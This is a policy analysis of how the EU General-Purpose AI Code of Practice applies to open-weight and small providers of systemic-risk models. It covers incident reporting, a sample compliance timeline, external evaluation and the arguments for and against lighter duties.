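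Open models are much easier to use as references than a competitor's closed models. But an open-weight model released after July 2025 by a company that hasn't signed the Code may not qualify, because the AI Office might never have received a Model Report for it. An open-weight provider's safest choice is probably its own earlier open-weight model. A closed model with the same benchmark scores would be a weaker comparison, since the chapter lists release strategy and the ease of removing safeguards among the sources of risk.

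### Tracking incidents without usage logs

A company that runs its model on its own servers can search its records after an incident, but a provider has no such records when someone runs a downloaded copy on a private computer. In the open questions included in the first draft, which the European Commission published, the drafters asked how open-weight providers could monitor released models "without major side effects for the downstream users", and which incident response processes would suit those providers.

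The second draft let companies choose methods that suited their way of releasing models, and required them to check user logs only "where applicable". Companies that lacked enough information from other sources had to use licence agreements that obliged businesses and users to share key evidence about systemic risks. One proposed target was for half of all licensees to report useful evidence about the most serious risks, which would have been hard to achieve for a model that anyone can download anonymously.

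The final chapter drops the licence requirement and the target. Under Commitment 9, every provider must review outside sources, such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. It must also help users and companies that modify or build on the model to report incidents by telling them about any direct reporting channels. It must consider the monitoring methods in Measure 3.5, which include bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws) and searches of software repositories and known malware. If the provider offers the model through its own service, it must monitor that service too.

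The provider reports what it can discover about an incident, "to the best of their knowledge", and records what is missing. This matters most for the root cause analysis, which should describe the inputs and outputs that led to the incident. An open-weight provider may never obtain these inputs and outputs unless the victim or the police recover the attacker's computer.

The chapter does not settle whether a provider must report an incident involving a copy of its model that someone else has modified. The chapter's definition of a model includes versions fine-tuned for different purposes, and the reporting duty covers incidents in which a model is indirectly involved. A cautious provider would therefore report such an incident unless the person who modified the model had become the provider of the modified version.

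### A timeline for an open release

Suppose a company signs the Code and plans to train a systemic-risk model, then release its weights on 1 June 2027. The company has no suitable reference model. The dates below are the latest possible and ignore public holidays.

| Date | What the company does |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | Estimates that training will take 4 × 10^25 operations |
| 25 January | Notifies the Commission |
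| 22 February | Confirms its Framework, four weeks after the notification |
| 1 March | Gives the AI Office the Framework, five business days later |
| 6 April | Opens a 20-business-day public call for external evaluators |
| 4 May | Starts 20 business days of external evaluation |
| 1 June | Sends the AI Office its Model Report and publishes the weights |
| 6 September | Learns that criminals used a downloaded copy to break into a software company |
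| 11 September | Submits its first incident report, within five days |
| 9 October and 6 November | Submits further reports, at intervals of four weeks |
| 15 November | Completes its corrective measures |
| 14 January 2028 | Submits its final report, within 60 days |

The evaluation schedule leaves no time to negotiate contracts or fix problems that the evaluators find, so a careful company would start well before April. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers submit their notifications, Frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports through a secure platform called EU SEND.

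The company could ask to send the full Model Report up to 15 business days late, by 22 June. It would need to submit an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, and the AI Office would have to regard the company as acting in good faith. The AI Office could still read the full report in time to seek the withdrawal of a closed model, but if the model were open, thousands of people might have the weights by then.

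The September break-in may also require the company to revise its Model Report and Framework. The company's corrective measures might include publishing a tool to detect similar attacks and strengthening the safeguards in its next model. The chapter counts an incident as resolved once the company has taken steps to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks, even if it has not recovered every copy of the model.

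If the model is still among the company's most capable ones, an updated Model Report is normally due by 1 December. The company can skip it if the model's capabilities, behaviour and "affordances" have not changed. Affordances include access to tools and computing power, which other developers may have expanded in the meantime, so an open-weight provider cannot assume it can skip the update just because the published weights are the same.

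### Published Frameworks

Mistral AI, Google and OpenAI have released open-weight models and are on the European Commission's list of Signatories. If they have systemic-risk models, the public may see only summaries of their Frameworks, with sensitive details removed.

The risk tiers would be the most informative part of an open-weight provider's Framework. Under Measure 1.1, a company describes the safeguards it would need once a model reaches each tier. If a tier calls for monitoring users or filtering every answer, the company cannot rely on those safeguards after publishing the model's weights. In a useful public summary, the company would identify the tier at which it stops releasing weights and state whether it tested its model after trying to remove the safeguards.

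Providers outside the Code, such as Meta, do not have to produce a Framework in this form. The Commission instead expects them to report how they comply with the Act, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's. It may also send them more requests for information and for access to their models. Much of this supervision is private. CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expected these to intensify after August 2026.

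## What are the arguments for and against lighter duties?

Companies, campaigners, researchers and politicians argued over these duties from the first draft in November 2024 until after the final text was published in July 2025. Supporters of lighter duties mostly complained that the requirements were costly and based on weak science. Opponents held that a dangerous model needs the same checks whoever makes it. The split was not simply between business and civil society, and some submissions used the burden on SMEs to argue for relief for companies of every size.

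### The case for lighter duties

Some compliance work takes about as much effort in a small company as in a large one. Suppose writing the Framework and Model Reports, running the evaluations and dealing with the AI Office takes ten full-time specialists. They would make up 0.5% of the staff at a laboratory with 2,000 employees, but 17% at a start-up with 60.

ACT | The App Association answered the official survey on the first draft of the AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) on 28 November 2024. It wrote that independent audits could be "prohibitively expensive" for SMEs, though it gave no figure, and that the Code would create a market for auditors at small companies' expense. It accepted that the risk assessment rules would probably improve safety to some degree. When asked whether the rules on boards should depend on a provider's size, ACT replied that the drafters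 should delete those rules altogether.

In spring 2025, after the third draft, ACT complained that SMEs were "still being sidelined in practice". It argued that the draft included promises of flexibility but no templates or simplified requirements that a small company could follow. It asked for tiers of duties based on size and capacity, as well as checklists, examples and fixed timetables for dealing with the AI Office.

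Hugging Face objected on scientific grounds to the third draft's requirement that providers assess four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. In March 2025, it accepted that developers could measure the risk of cyberattacks, and expected small ones to reduce the cost by working together. But it argued that there were no established scientific methods for assessing the other three. It said a rich company could still produce results that looked relevant, while a small open developer that relied on shared, public research could not. Hugging Face feared that this would concentrate the market further. The final chapter kept all four risks.

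Some civil society groups agreed. CDT Europe (2024), a digital rights organisation in Brussels, warned that work on speculative dangers would use up resources needed to address proven ones, particularly at SMEs and poorly funded open-source projects. But it also wanted to widen the rule on discrimination and add privacy violations and sexual abuse imagery to the list of risks. Its proposals would have changed what small providers worked on, but might not have reduced their workload.

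The larger industry campaigns sought relief for companies in general. In April 2025, fifteen European associations, including Bitkom and Allied for Startups, called the third draft "encouraging - but still insufficient" in *A Code of Practice that works for Europe*. They objected to heavy reporting duties and to legal uncertainty for companies that modify models. The Commission addressed this uncertainty in July with its one-third test for modifications.

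Also in July, the chief executives of 44 companies asked for a two-year delay to the AI Act. They included the heads of Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Europe's biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU's landmark AI Act* (2025). Euronews (2025) reported that they wanted the pause to cover the duties for general-purpose models that were due to start that August. Those duties took effect on time.

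### The case for duties that follow the model's risk

On 25 March 2025, politicians who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (published in full by Fortune, 2025), Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) objected that the third draft made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. As they read the Act, a model poses systemic risk because of its capabilities or its reach, and its provider must then assess every systemic risk it may pose. They did not discuss small companies, but their reading would require a small provider to assess all of these risks too. It does not rule out a shorter report.

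A small company may also have the weakest controls. It may have no security team, no specialist in biological weapons and no executive who can delay a release without risking the next funding round. Outside checks are therefore more useful at such a company, even though the same shortage of staff makes the duties expensive to meet.

More than 40 signatories, including the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu, asked the Commission's president on 25 June 2025 for mandatory third-party testing, partly to stop commercial pressure inside companies from rushing a release. They expected most of the duties to fall on only five to fifteen companies and to overlap with what those companies were already doing, according to CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice*.

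They also argued that weaker rules would hurt small companies by shifting "the burden of AI Act compliance to startups and SMEs", as quoted in CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code as Nobel Laureates Warn*. Most small AI companies build on models that others have trained. If the original developer tests a model badly, the companies that use it have to find the faults themselves, with less information and less money. This is a good answer to trade associations whose members mainly buy access to models, but it does not apply to the rare small company that trains its own systemic-risk model.

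Expert opinion gives some support to strict duties. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of 76 specialists in fields such as AI safety, critical infrastructure and discrimination, who judged 27 measures. The three that stood out were reporting incidents and sharing security information, third-party audits before release, and risk assessments before release. The survey covered effectiveness and technical feasibility, so its results don't rebut ACT's point that an effective measure can still cost too much for a small company.

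Critics can add that a mistake with an open-weight model is permanent, because the provider cannot recall downloaded copies. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, Torchio and Goodger (2025) criticised the final Code because companies need not give regulators a full Model Report until release, when it may be too late to act on a new danger. They proposed interim reports before release for all systemic-risk models, but the change would matter most for open-weight ones.

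Some members of the European Parliament thought the final text had already conceded too much. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said providers had won "important concessions" and had no excuse not to comply. He and four colleagues also accused the Commission of allowing weaker rules on risk and late cuts to public transparency, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

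### The dispute over external assessment

The sharpest disagreement was over whether outsiders must test a model before its release. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records that some stakeholders wanted stricter requirements than those in the first draft, while others wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary. Providers argued that there were not yet enough established assessors, and that the duty could be onerous and could turn into a system of prior approval. The Parliament's working group on the Act, by contrast, asked for a mandatory assessment "by an independent expert" shortly before the second draft came out, according to Stieffatre's *MEPs make their first reports on code of good practice*.

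The drafters compromised in the second draft, which required a provider to use outside assessors for a particular risk only if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. A provider that searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor could rely on its own assessment and explain why. To calm fears that outside assessment would amount to prior approval, the drafters required the results only at release and let providers reject the assessors' recommendations.

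Neither side was satisfied with the provisions on external evaluation. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper from the German parliament's lobbying register, argues that few experts can assess a model's systemic risks and that there is no agreed way to validate their tests. It also notes that recital 114 of the Act allows internal or external testing. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, another unsigned paper from the register, warns of bottlenecks and leaked trade secrets. On the other side, the human rights organisation WITNESS complained in March 2025 of "a retreat from default third‑party evaluation", as it recalled in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) wanted accredited evaluators with no conflicts of interest.

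The final chapter makes external evaluation the default, with exceptions for similarly safe or safer models and for companies that cannot find an evaluator. Torchio and Goodger welcomed this, and expected the first exception to have little effect because companies want each new model to stand out from existing ones. That is true of the market leaders, but a small or open-weight developer that is catching up could more easily match an older reference model, so the exception may help these developers most.

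The second exception could have a perverse effect. If evaluators are scarce, large laboratories can book them early and pay more, so the companies left without one will tend to be small ones, which are also the most likely to lack their own experts.

The AI Office could reduce this problem by helping small providers, if it has the staff. The Code's chairs wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200, according to the statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. The signatories of the June 2025 letter had already asked for the same numbers. ACT also had doubts about the office's capacity, so more staff is one of the few remedies that would address concerns on both sides.

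### Does a company's size track its risk?

The cost of reaching the Act's threshold shows how small a provider of a systemic-risk model could be. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for training, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second if it runs at 40% of its theoretical peak. The calculation is then:

- 10^25 operations ÷ 4 × 10^14 per second = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^10 ÷ 3,600 = about 7 million chip-hours
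- 7 million chip-hours × $2 = about $14 million

About 3,200 chips could finish the job in 90 days. Renting them would cost about $14 million at $2 an hour per chip, or $28 million at $4. Newer chips do more work per hour but usually cost more to rent. These figures leave out failed runs, experiments, data and salaries. Even if those raised the lower figure fivefold, the total would be about $70 million, which a start-up could raise from investors.

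Such a start-up could easily count as an SME. The laboratory described earlier, with 200 employees and €1 billion in the bank, could pay for the basic training run about 70 times over. SME status is therefore not a reliable sign that a company cannot make a dangerous model or cannot afford to test one.

A provider's size is more closely related to how many people its model reaches. If a company runs its model only on its own servers and has few customers, a fault will usually affect fewer people than the same fault in a popular chatbot. This no longer holds once the company publishes the weights, because a ten-person team's model can then spread as widely as a large corporation's. Having few users also does less to limit risks such as biological weapons, where a single capable user might be enough to cause a disaster.

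Fixed costs are a good reason to spare a small company duplicate paperwork or a separate audit department, but not to let it test a dangerous model less thoroughly.

### Are any small providers in scope?

In July 2025, *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) put the number of models above the threshold at about 33. It called this a "notable discrepancy" with the drafters' assumption of 5 to 15 providers. But one provider can have several models. Fifteen providers with two or three each would account for all 33, so the figures did not disprove the assumption at the time.

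The assumption looks less likely to hold in the future. Training costs in the tens of millions of dollars make the chairs' warning about hundreds of models plausible. Hugging Face had already rejected the 5-to-15 figure in March 2025, because small teams were building state-of-the-art systems from other people's open work.

In December 2024, the European Commission promised to clarify how it would classify models, drawing on a study by its Joint Research Centre (*General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, 2024). Its July 2025 guidelines kept the 10^25 figure.

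The list of Signatories does not show whether the governance commitments bind any SME or SMC. In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies, plus xAI, which had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are far too large for any SME relief. Smaller companies such as Pleias, Dweve and Open Hippo also signed, but a company can sign without having a systemic-risk model to which those commitments would apply.

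Mistral AI is an important case because it is a European developer of open-weight models and is much younger and smaller than Google or Microsoft. Its chief executive joined the call for a delay on 3 July 2025, but the company had signed the Code by the time Soder and Prović published their brief two weeks later. Its eligibility for the lighter rules depends on its accounts, and above all on whether it has stayed below the SMC limit of 750 staff.

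Meta, the best-known company to refuse to sign the Code, gave reasons unrelated to company size. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He also shared the concern of the 44 chief executives that the rules would hold back AI in Europe. Lighter duties for SMEs would not have addressed any of these objections.

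The leading Chinese developers of open-weight models, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, are not on the list either. Changes to the Code's text would affect them only indirectly, although Article 55 applies to any systemic-risk model they place on the EU market.

### Does openness lower or raise systemic risk?

Openness can make a model safer by letting more people examine it, as Hugging Face argued. Outsiders can study an open model without the company's permission, including universities that could never train a large model themselves. Open models also give start-ups an alternative to a few large suppliers.

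Supporters add that critics should count only the marginal risk, the extra danger compared with existing technology such as search engines. CDT Europe cited a 2024 academic paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues and a US government agency report from the same year, which found little evidence of a substantial marginal risk in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. AI has become much more capable since then, particularly at hacking, so these findings are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

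The main argument against openness is that users can remove the safeguards and nobody can monitor what they do afterwards. ACT, which wanted lighter duties, conceded in November 2024 that open-source approaches might not prevent misuse as effectively.

The case for lighter duties on open models depends partly on how far they trail closed ones, and both sides can cite that gap. If closed models are always ahead, defenders can use them to find and repair software flaws before an equally capable model becomes available for download, so an open release adds less risk than its test scores alone would indicate. But a criminal may prefer an older model that never refuses a request over a newer one whose provider filters answers and closes suspicious accounts. A lead of a few months may be enough to patch important software, but it is probably too short to develop and stockpile a vaccine.

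A short gap would also complicate the chairs' proposal to apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier. Suppose a closed model reaches a dangerous level of hacking ability in January 2027, and its provider controls the risk by monitoring users. Six months later, an open-weight model reaches the same level. The frontier would have advanced by then, so the open model might fall outside the narrower rules, even though its provider could not monitor users. A threshold that rises with the frontier would spare small and open developers a lot of work, but it would be safe only if society had already learned to cope with the capabilities that fall below it.
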